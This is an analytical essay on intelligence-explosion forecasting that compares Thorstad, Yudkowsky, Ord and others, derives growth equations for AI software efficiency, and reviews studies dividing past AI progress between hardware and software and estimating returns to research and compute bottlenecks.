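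The weakness of arguing from a limit is that the limit may be very far away. Recalcitrance becomes infinite for a system that already calculates perfectly, but a system that calculates badly may still be easy to improve. For example, a doctor may have to work out which of 100 possible conditions a patient has. Any combination may be present, so there are about 10^30 possibilities. That is too many for an exact calculation, so both doctors and computers must take shortcuts, and the best shortcuts could be much better than a human doctor's. Similarly, hardware limits how many operations a computer performs per second, but not how much a clever program can accomplish with each one.

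The point about priors is true by definition and rules out little. An AI that has worked through a thousand problems can use them to choose a better starting point for the next. Benthall would count this as learning from data, but it needs no new data, and an engineer would call it a software improvement.

Benthall's analysis gives good reason to think that software gains have a limit, but not that the limit is near human level. If it were, further progress would have to come from data and hardware.

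### Thorstad and Yudkowsky on returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad expects returns to diminish early enough to prevent an explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 they needed eighteen times as much research to keep up that pace as they had in 1971.

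Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face this too, because the problems get harder whoever works on them. He adds that even a small decline becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round achieved 5% less than the one before, the fiftieth would achieve about 8% as much as the first.

Bottlenecks could slow progress too. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a program's work but not the rest, the whole program becomes at most ten times faster. Self-improvement may also depend on mines, power stations and chip factories, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

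Thorstad is especially wary of extrapolating from a short period of rapid growth. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that more intelligent systems are always proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and pointed to how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the pattern will last. As a caution, he cites a well-known model from 1960 that predicted the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

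Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. Two of his examples are the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs, but a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. He also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure that kept growing exponentially. METR has since supplied one with its time horizon, though the computing power behind the systems it measures has also grown exponentially.

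In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defends the opposite view. He asks how much an AI gets back when it invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking, and compares this return to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

Yudkowsky describes what the world might look like in each case. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. Using natural logarithms, an AI that puts in 100 units of work gains 4.61 units of ability. If it adds those to its work and tries again, the gain rises to 4.65 and stays there. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he roughly attributes to Robin Hanson. If k is far above 1, the first AI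 to get sustained returns improves itself very quickly and leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the improvements do not seem to have become drastically harder to find. People have also built agriculture, science and computers without being able to use any of them to redesign their brains. An AI could use its advances to redesign itself, so Yudkowsky expects it to grow much faster.

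Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but it does count against the idea that better minds require exponentially more effort at every step. However, natural selection tries out random variations, so its pace is a poor guide to what engineers would find hard. Brains also grew over the same period, so part of the gain came from something like extra hardware. Yudkowsky's k also combines hardware and software improvements, since the AI in his explosion scenario might rewrite its own code or buy or steal time on more servers.

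Thorstad's evidence shows that research gets harder, while Yudkowsky's argument is about how much more research an improved AI could do. Both could be right. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which increases faster, the difficulty of research or the AI's capacity to do it, so we need an equation that includes both.

### The growth equation

Economists had already studied a similar problem in human technology. In 1995 Charles Jones published a growth model in which new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. With a constant number of researchers, technology in this model cannot keep up even exponential growth. Jones suggested that it had grown exponentially in practice because the population had too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a version for AI that replaces the human researchers with the AI labour of the efficiency models, L = C × A:

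dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, and C is the hardware devoted to research. The constant δ is the basic productivity of the research. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work and poor coordination. At λ = 0.5, four times as many AI researchers achieve only twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out human researchers, so it applies once AI does essentially all the research.

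In Bostrom's terms, effort is (CA)^λ and recalcitrance is A^(β−1)/δ. Whenever β lies between 0 and 1, recalcitrance falls as software improves, even though ideas are getting harder to find. This is because Bostrom measures gains in units, whereas economists usually measure them in percentages. If β = 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, recalcitrance halves, so one more unit of efficiency takes half as much effort as before. But a 1% improvement is now four times as many units, so it takes twice as much effort.

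The same confusion affects a dispute over Bostrom's steepest scenario, in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I because capacity keeps doubling at roughly its historical pace under constant effort. In an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad (2022) objected that effort in chip research had not been constant, and he took its eighteenfold increase as evidence that hardware recalcitrance had risen.

By Bostrom's definition, recalcitrance had fallen. Between 1971 and 2014, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times, so the amount that chipmakers added each year grew about two-million-fold. This took only eighteen times the effort, which means recalcitrance fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom's formula requires a two-million-fold fall, so Thorstad is right that it exaggerates. His stronger objection is that doubling a computer's capacity may not double its intelligence. If each doubling adds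 only a fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold.

To see whether growth accelerates, divide both sides of the growth equation by A. This gives the proportional growth rate of software:

(dA/dt)/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Suppose that C is fixed and A doubles. The AI researchers get 2^λ times as much done, but each percentage gain takes 2^β times as much work. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, they get 1.52 times as much done and each gain takes 1.41 times as much work, so software grows about 7% faster than before. If β is 0.8 instead, each gain takes 1.74 times as much work, and growth slows by about 13%.

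Software progress on fixed hardware therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles (strictly, when that effort grows at a steady rate). Thorstad's examples from medicine and chipmaking are good evidence that β is above zero, but they do not show that it is above λ, as he would need to rule out acceleration.

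### Steady growth fed by hardware

When r is below 1, software progress on fixed hardware slows down. But companies keep buying and building computers, which changes the result considerably.

Suppose that r = 0.8 and that hardware doubles once. Twice as many AI researchers can now run, and as their work accumulates, it yields 0.8 of a doubling in software efficiency. Better software lets still more researchers run on the same computers, which adds another 0.64 of a doubling, then 0.51, and so on. Each gain is 0.8 times the previous one, so the gains add up to a finite total of four doublings.

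If hardware keeps growing at a rate g, software settles at a steady rate s. Research effort then grows at g + s, because AI labour is hardware multiplied by software efficiency. Software grows r times as fast as research effort, so

s = r(g + s), and therefore s = r·g / (1 − r)

Effective compute also grows at g + s. The results for several values of r are:

| r | Software growth, relative to hardware growth | Growth in effective compute, relative to hardware growth |
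|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 |

At r = 0.5, software improves as fast as hardware grows. At r = 0.8, it improves four times as fast, so software accounts for four-fifths of the growth in effective compute. All of this growth still counts as hardware-driven under the definition used here, because it would slow if the stock of hardware stopped growing.

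The slowdown could take years to become obvious. Suppose λ = 0.8 and β = 1, with hardware doubling every year and software doubling four times a year. If hardware stops growing, software's growth rate takes about 1.8 years to halve, and software doubles five more times in that period. The growth rate falls to a quarter of its original value about 5.4 years after hardware stops growing. A forecaster who saw software still improving rapidly after the first year could easily conclude, wrongly, that its progress no longer depended on hardware growth.

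The table also shows that the forecast is sensitive to r when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the growth rate of software. If r is exactly 1, growing hardware makes software's growth rate rise exponentially. If r is above 1, software growth accelerates even without more hardware, and in the equation software reaches infinity in finite time.

All of this follows from the equation, not from observation. It assumes that λ and β stay the same while software improves many times over, that software efficiency has no ceiling, and that extra computing power is as useful for research as extra efficiency. The value of r has to be estimated from data.

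The notation also varies between estimates. Toby Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the total power of A in the growth equation, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they usually differ. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 0.5 and Ord's exponent is 0.8. Putting 0.8 into the formula for steady growth would predict that software improves four times as fast as hardware, when the right answer is equally fast.

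The exponent is useful for describing growth on fixed hardware. Growth is linear when the exponent is 0, quadratic when it is 0.5, and exponential when it is 1. Growth can still be extremely steep when the exponent is just below 1. Ord calculates that an exponent of 0.999 makes growth proportional to the thousandth power of time.

### Generation time

Ord's own contribution concerns the implicit assumption in all these equations that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, AI researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this loop its generation time, a term also used in the study of epidemics and nuclear reactions.

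The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much generation time can matter. Yudkowsky reports that its k was 1.0006 and that it doubled in strength every two minutes. The reaction grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If all the neutrons had arrived immediately and k had been the same, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

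Generation time also determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If the improvements instead arrive in yearly rounds that each add A² to A, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any finite number of rounds.

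A finite-time singularity, meaning growth to infinity by a definite date, therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that this happens if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to keep their total finite. If the first round takes a year and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, all the rounds together take ten years. But if the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the rounds become arbitrarily short.

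The size of the improvements matters little compared with how quickly the rounds shorten. Adding just one unit per round leads to a singularity if the rounds shorten quickly enough, while no improvement is large enough if they shorten too slowly. AI could shorten the rounds, for example, by repeatedly designing faster computers to run on, as in a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. If generation time reaches a minimum and each round improves the system by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential. He sketches a takeoff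 that begins with exponential growth at human speed, accelerates while AI shortens generation times, settles into much faster exponential growth, and finally levels off as improvements run out.

Accelerating growth is weak evidence of an approaching singularity. If a system's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, the system would outgrow every exponential but never become infinite. Its doubling time would shrink towards zero, even if its generation time stayed fixed. A forecaster should record both times, since the doubling time measures how fast the system is improving and the generation time measures how soon each improvement can contribute to the next.

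Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AI's work on AI will probably not cause an intelligence explosion. But even if his mathematics is right, rapid progress is no safer. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the previous human pace.

If each improvement takes a fixed time to have an effect, software falls behind where it would otherwise be, but its hardware-driven growth still settles at the rate r·g/(1 − r). A forecaster who expects r to stay below 1 therefore needs to know the generation time mainly to judge how soon a change in hardware spending will affect software.

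## Dividing past AI progress between hardware and software

To use the growth equations, a forecaster needs to know how fast hardware and software have grown. Economists divide past growth among its causes using growth accounting. They measure how fast each input has grown, then work out its share of total growth. For AI, this is usually the growth in effective compute.

### The three growth rates

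Genewein and colleagues start from three annual growth rates that have been fairly steady over the past decade. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5× a year, and spending on AI hardware about 2.5× a year. Together, these increase physical computing power 3.75× a year, close to the 4× annual growth of the largest training runs. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3× a year, so each year developers need about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same performance. Multiplying all three rates gives the growth in effective compute, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

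The simplest way to find each factor's share is to count doublings. If hardware doubles and software becomes four times as efficient, effective compute grows eightfold. That is three doublings, two of which come from software. Logarithms give the count when growth is not a whole number of doublings. For example, the base-2 logarithm of 1.5 is 0.58, so growth of 1.5× is 0.58 of a doubling.

| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of the total |
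|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5× | 0.58 | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | 1.32 | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 1.58 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25× | 3.49 | 100% |

On these figures, hardware accounted for 55% of the growth and software for 45%. More than two-thirds of the hardware growth came from companies spending more, and the rest came from better chips.

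Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of 6× a year for algorithmic efficiency. Using 6× instead of 3×, effective compute grows 22.5× a year and software's share rises to 58%. The two sides contribute equally when algorithmic efficiency grows 3.75× a year, which lies between the two estimates, so the figures don't show which side contributed more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year for algorithmic efficiency and about 5× a year for the computation used in the largest training runs, which puts software's share between 30% and 53%.

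### Estimating efficiency from past models

Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency. One way is to pick a level of performance and see how much computation developers needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and found that matching it took 44 times less computation by 2019.

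This method can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If training efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

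The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, as Ho and colleagues did in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew nearly 3× a year. Across their ten best-fitting statistical models, the halving time ranged from 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to efficiency growth of 256× to 1.6× a year.

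Their method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Ho's review concedes that this could have made the estimate up to nine times too fast. Training runs also grew while algorithms improved, so it is hard to tell from the data which one made the models better.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To find out what computation does by itself, they turned to three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained several sizes of model with the same algorithms and data. They described the relationship as

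C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training computation. The slope k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Computation alone would have had to grow by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, to produce the same gain. This is the higher estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite.

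The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. If k is low, computation explains little of the improvement, and the rest is attributed to software. Llama 2 alone implies software progress of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× (no software progress) to 50×.

Ho's best guess in the review is that software efficiency grows 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. If physical computing power grows 3.75× a year, software's share of progress is between 34% and 75% across that range. But Ho also finds such fast growth suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different.

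### Gains that came from scale

To find where past efficiency gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with particular innovations removed and measured how much more computation the models needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the innovations together achieved only 7.9×. This is far less than the gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho's 2024 estimate.

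Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the difference to gains that grow with scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. At an easy performance target, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation. At a harder target, which took larger training runs, it needed about one twenty-ninth. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gave an advantage of 352×. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at scale, contributed a factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

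Counted in doublings, 88% of that gain depended on scale. A single invention from 2017 could therefore keep producing measured software progress for years because companies were training larger models. The 352× gain required both the Transformer and larger training runs, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. But if hardware had stopped growing in 2017, much of this gain would never have appeared. Growth accounting classifies this kind of growth as software progress, even though hardware drives it.

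The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. These models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so their rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

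The main weakness of these results is that they extrapolate from small experiments. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the training runs of 2023 used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the experiments. A small error in the trend could change the 352× figure considerably. The study also leaves out innovations since 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

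### Better data and hidden computation

Much of the algorithmic progress measured in these studies may be progress in data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), noting that developers had moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often artificial text. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and new model designs.

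Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, while newer designs improved it only 3.7-fold. Going from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57× a year.

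These results may not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models have limited capacity and so need more carefully selected training text, whereas large models have room for lower-quality text. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up as an efficiency gain when every run is small.

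Better data is a software improvement in that the training run itself needs no extra chips, but producing the data may take a lot of hardware. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3% of the computation to train. A study that counts only DistilBERT's training records an efficiency gain of over thirty times and ignores the computation needed to train BERT first.

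The table shows how much these disagreements matter. It assumes that physical computing power grows 3.75× a year throughout, although the studies cover different periods.

| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Software's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09× | 6% |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 2.1× | 36% |
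| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3× | 45% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 58% |
| Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review | 10× | 64% |

The low figures come from experiments on small models, and the high ones from the records of models that companies released. If many gains appear only at scale, that would explain much of the gap. The experiments also leave out some sources of progress, such as synthetic data, while the released models may have used computation that nobody counted. A forecaster asking what would happen if hardware stopped growing should give the low figures more weight than someone who only wants to describe the past.

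### Which hardware to count

The hardware side of the calculation looks more certain, but it depends on whose hardware is counted. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that training computation explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period, or between three and four times a year, which is in line with other estimates. But they estimated that the top models' training computation grew about 5,000-fold.

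This comparison almost certainly overstates hardware's role. The 5,000-fold increase is from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of the study's data, to GPT-4.5, the best at the end, which came out less than two years later. At the growth rate of 5× a year given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training runs would have grown less than 25-fold in that time. The study's evidence on smaller models is more useful. Among major developers, software reduced the computation needed to reach a modest score 50-fold. Companies without access to the largest computers may therefore get more of their progress from software than the leaders do.

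For AI as a whole, the natural measure is the total computing power of the chips sold. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the amount sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT, it had grown about 6×. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. This 2.5× already includes improvements in chips, unlike the 2.5× growth in spending in the calculation by Genewein and colleagues, which has to be multiplied by 1.5 to account for them.

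If total computing power grows 2.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, software accounts for 55% of progress. The same estimate of software progress can therefore make software the larger factor across the industry but the smaller one at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a higher growth rate for total capacity, 3.3× a year, but it covers the period since 2022, which includes the 2023 surge.

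The leading AI companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on computing is rising 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power every year, even OpenAI's computing power is growing about 4.5× a year. That can't continue indefinitely unless the world's total grows faster. A company that started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grew at this rate, while the total grew 2.5× a year, would need all of it within about four years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests the leading companies can still increase their share, since most AI computing power probably goes to other uses. But part of the recent hardware growth at the frontier has come from taking a larger share of the supply, so a forecaster should not project it forward as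 if it came from new chips alone.

Spending may also respond to software progress. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, presumably in part because its models had become good enough to attract customers and investors. Suppose a better algorithm doubles a company's efficiency, and the extra revenue lets it buy twice as many chips. Growth accounting would attribute half of the resulting progress to hardware, even though the company would not have bought the extra chips without the algorithm. None of these studies measures how large this effect has been.

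### Experiments and time horizons

Hardware can also cause software progress. Researchers test new ideas by training models, often at large scale, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. An improvement counted as software progress in growth accounting may have taken thousands of chips to find.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth of METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that software improves only through experiments that use computing power. Software efficiency then settles at a growth rate r times that of experimental computing power, where r is the returns to research. If computing power for training and experiments grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

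To check part of their model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers varied the amount of computation but kept the algorithms nearly the same. In both, ten times as much training computation made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, though it seemed to weaken for the largest models. This supports the link between computation and time horizons, but it doesn't test whether experiments alone drive software progress.

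Whitfill and colleagues also estimated that algorithmic efficiency had grown about 3.5× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined this with growth of 4.5× a year in training computation and attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, with a range of 31% to 71%. But in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, software gains also depend on hardware, so the time horizon would eventually stop growing if computing power did. Software's share of past growth is therefore a poor guide to how much growth would continue without new chips.

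Adding human researchers to the model changes this only slightly. Using estimates for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving the growth in computing power would reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This implies roughly nine-tenths of the growth still depends on hardware. They add that a slowdown in computing would probably come with a slowdown in hiring, since the same investment pays for both.

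They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

Some later evidence fits the model less well. According to METR's updated figures, which Tadepalli cites, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole. Ho also notes that in one recent year AI became more capable without much growth in training computation. These findings don't refute the model, because companies may have put more computing power into experiments instead, but they suggest that software progress can speed up for a while without larger training runs.

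The model's forecasts also assume that AI's own work will not become an important input to software research. Whitfill and colleagues use an r of about 0.95 for OpenAI, so software in their model grows 0.95 times as fast as hardware. Once AI does essentially all the research, software would grow 19 times as fast as hardware, according to the formula r·g/(1 − r). People still did most of the research from 2019 to 2025, so data from those years can't show which growth rate to expect in future.

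## Testing whether software progress could sustain itself on fixed hardware

Chips, staff and software have all grown together, so the historical record does not show how software would progress alone. Researchers use a thought experiment in which a company has AI that can do AI research. The company stops buying chips and hiring people, while its AI systems keep improving the software they run on. If progress still accelerates, the result is a software intelligence explosion. If progress slows down, lasting growth has to come from something other than software, in practice mostly new chips.

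In the growth equation, the answer depends only on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. But the equation assumes that research consists of thinking, without experiments, and that AI can do all of it. Most disagreement about the test is over what happens if either assumption is wrong.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the test with AI systems that write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The third needs 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5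 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

Software progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think the best AI systems now improve by very roughly that much in a year from hardware and software together.

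To estimate r, they compared how often software efficiency had doubled with how often human research effort had. The most relevant data came from image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, Epoch AI had put r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

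Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates of r upwards for two reasons. They thought r might double because better prompting, fine-tuning and tools multiply the gains from better training, and might double again because AI also gains new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess was that r is between 1 and 4. Nobody has measured either effect, and without these adjustments most of the estimates relevant to AI are not far from 1.

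They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because the human researchers in the data had more computing power every year. That let the researchers run more experiments and make the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have no new scales to explore. The lower range gives little guidance on whether the true value is above or below 1.

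Eth and Davidson add that hardware will in reality keep growing, which they say makes an intelligence explosion even more likely. But steady hardware growth does not change r, so it could turn a fizzle into steady growth but not into an explosion.

Later estimates are similar. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and obtained central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. GovAI calculates that if r stayed in this range and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

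Ho and Whitfill have little faith in the data. They measured research effort by counting published papers on language, which misses ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including more university research might raise r. They also point out that the growth equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It implies that an infinite number of excellent researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

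### Researchers who share a fixed number of chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 10,000 chips, so each researcher can run experiments on 100 chips. It then adds 9,900 AI researchers, which run on separate computers, but no more chips for experiments. If every idea needs a test on 100 chips, the company can still test only 100 ideas at a time. But if the AI researchers can learn as much from one chip as the original researchers learned from 100, the company gets a hundred times as much research done.

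Economists describe how easily one input can take the place of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, researchers and chips are useful only in a fixed proportion. Between 0 and 1, extra researchers help, but the fixed stock of chips sets a ceiling on how much research gets done. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. A standard formula is

research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

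Here K is the number of chips and L the number of researchers, each set to 1 at the start. With K fixed, research grows as follows:

| Elasticity σ | 100 times as many researchers | A million times as many | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the test. If σ is above 1, researchers can substitute for chips, and software progress still accelerates if r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, only part of the research effort grows when AI labour does, so r has to be multiplied by labour's share of that effort. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible,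 because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The middle case is already discouraging. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes to computing and one-third to labour. Multiplying by labour's share lowers their values for r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. The same adjustment would lower Eth and Davidson's original range of 1 to 4 to 0.33 to 1.33, which is below the 0.5 to 2 they settled on.

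To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by shifting most of their spending towards computing, then computing and researchers are good substitutes. In the baseline analysis, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per researcher, which gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

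The alternative analysis assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies do not seem to have responded by substituting researchers for experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is within statistical error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

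Both results rest on weak data, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also did not know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-scale experiments each year. They concede that the assumption could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong.

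The baseline estimate is not much more reliable. In one of their checks, calculating the price of computing differently lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. They also note that if the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The study shows that the answer depends on whether researchers need frontier-scale experiments, but it cannot determine whether they do.

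### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a shortage of computing power would soon stop a software explosion. They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they used the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, about 0.7, as an example. In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.7 and equal weights, AI research could never go more than about six times as fast as now, however many AI researchers joined in and however clever they were.

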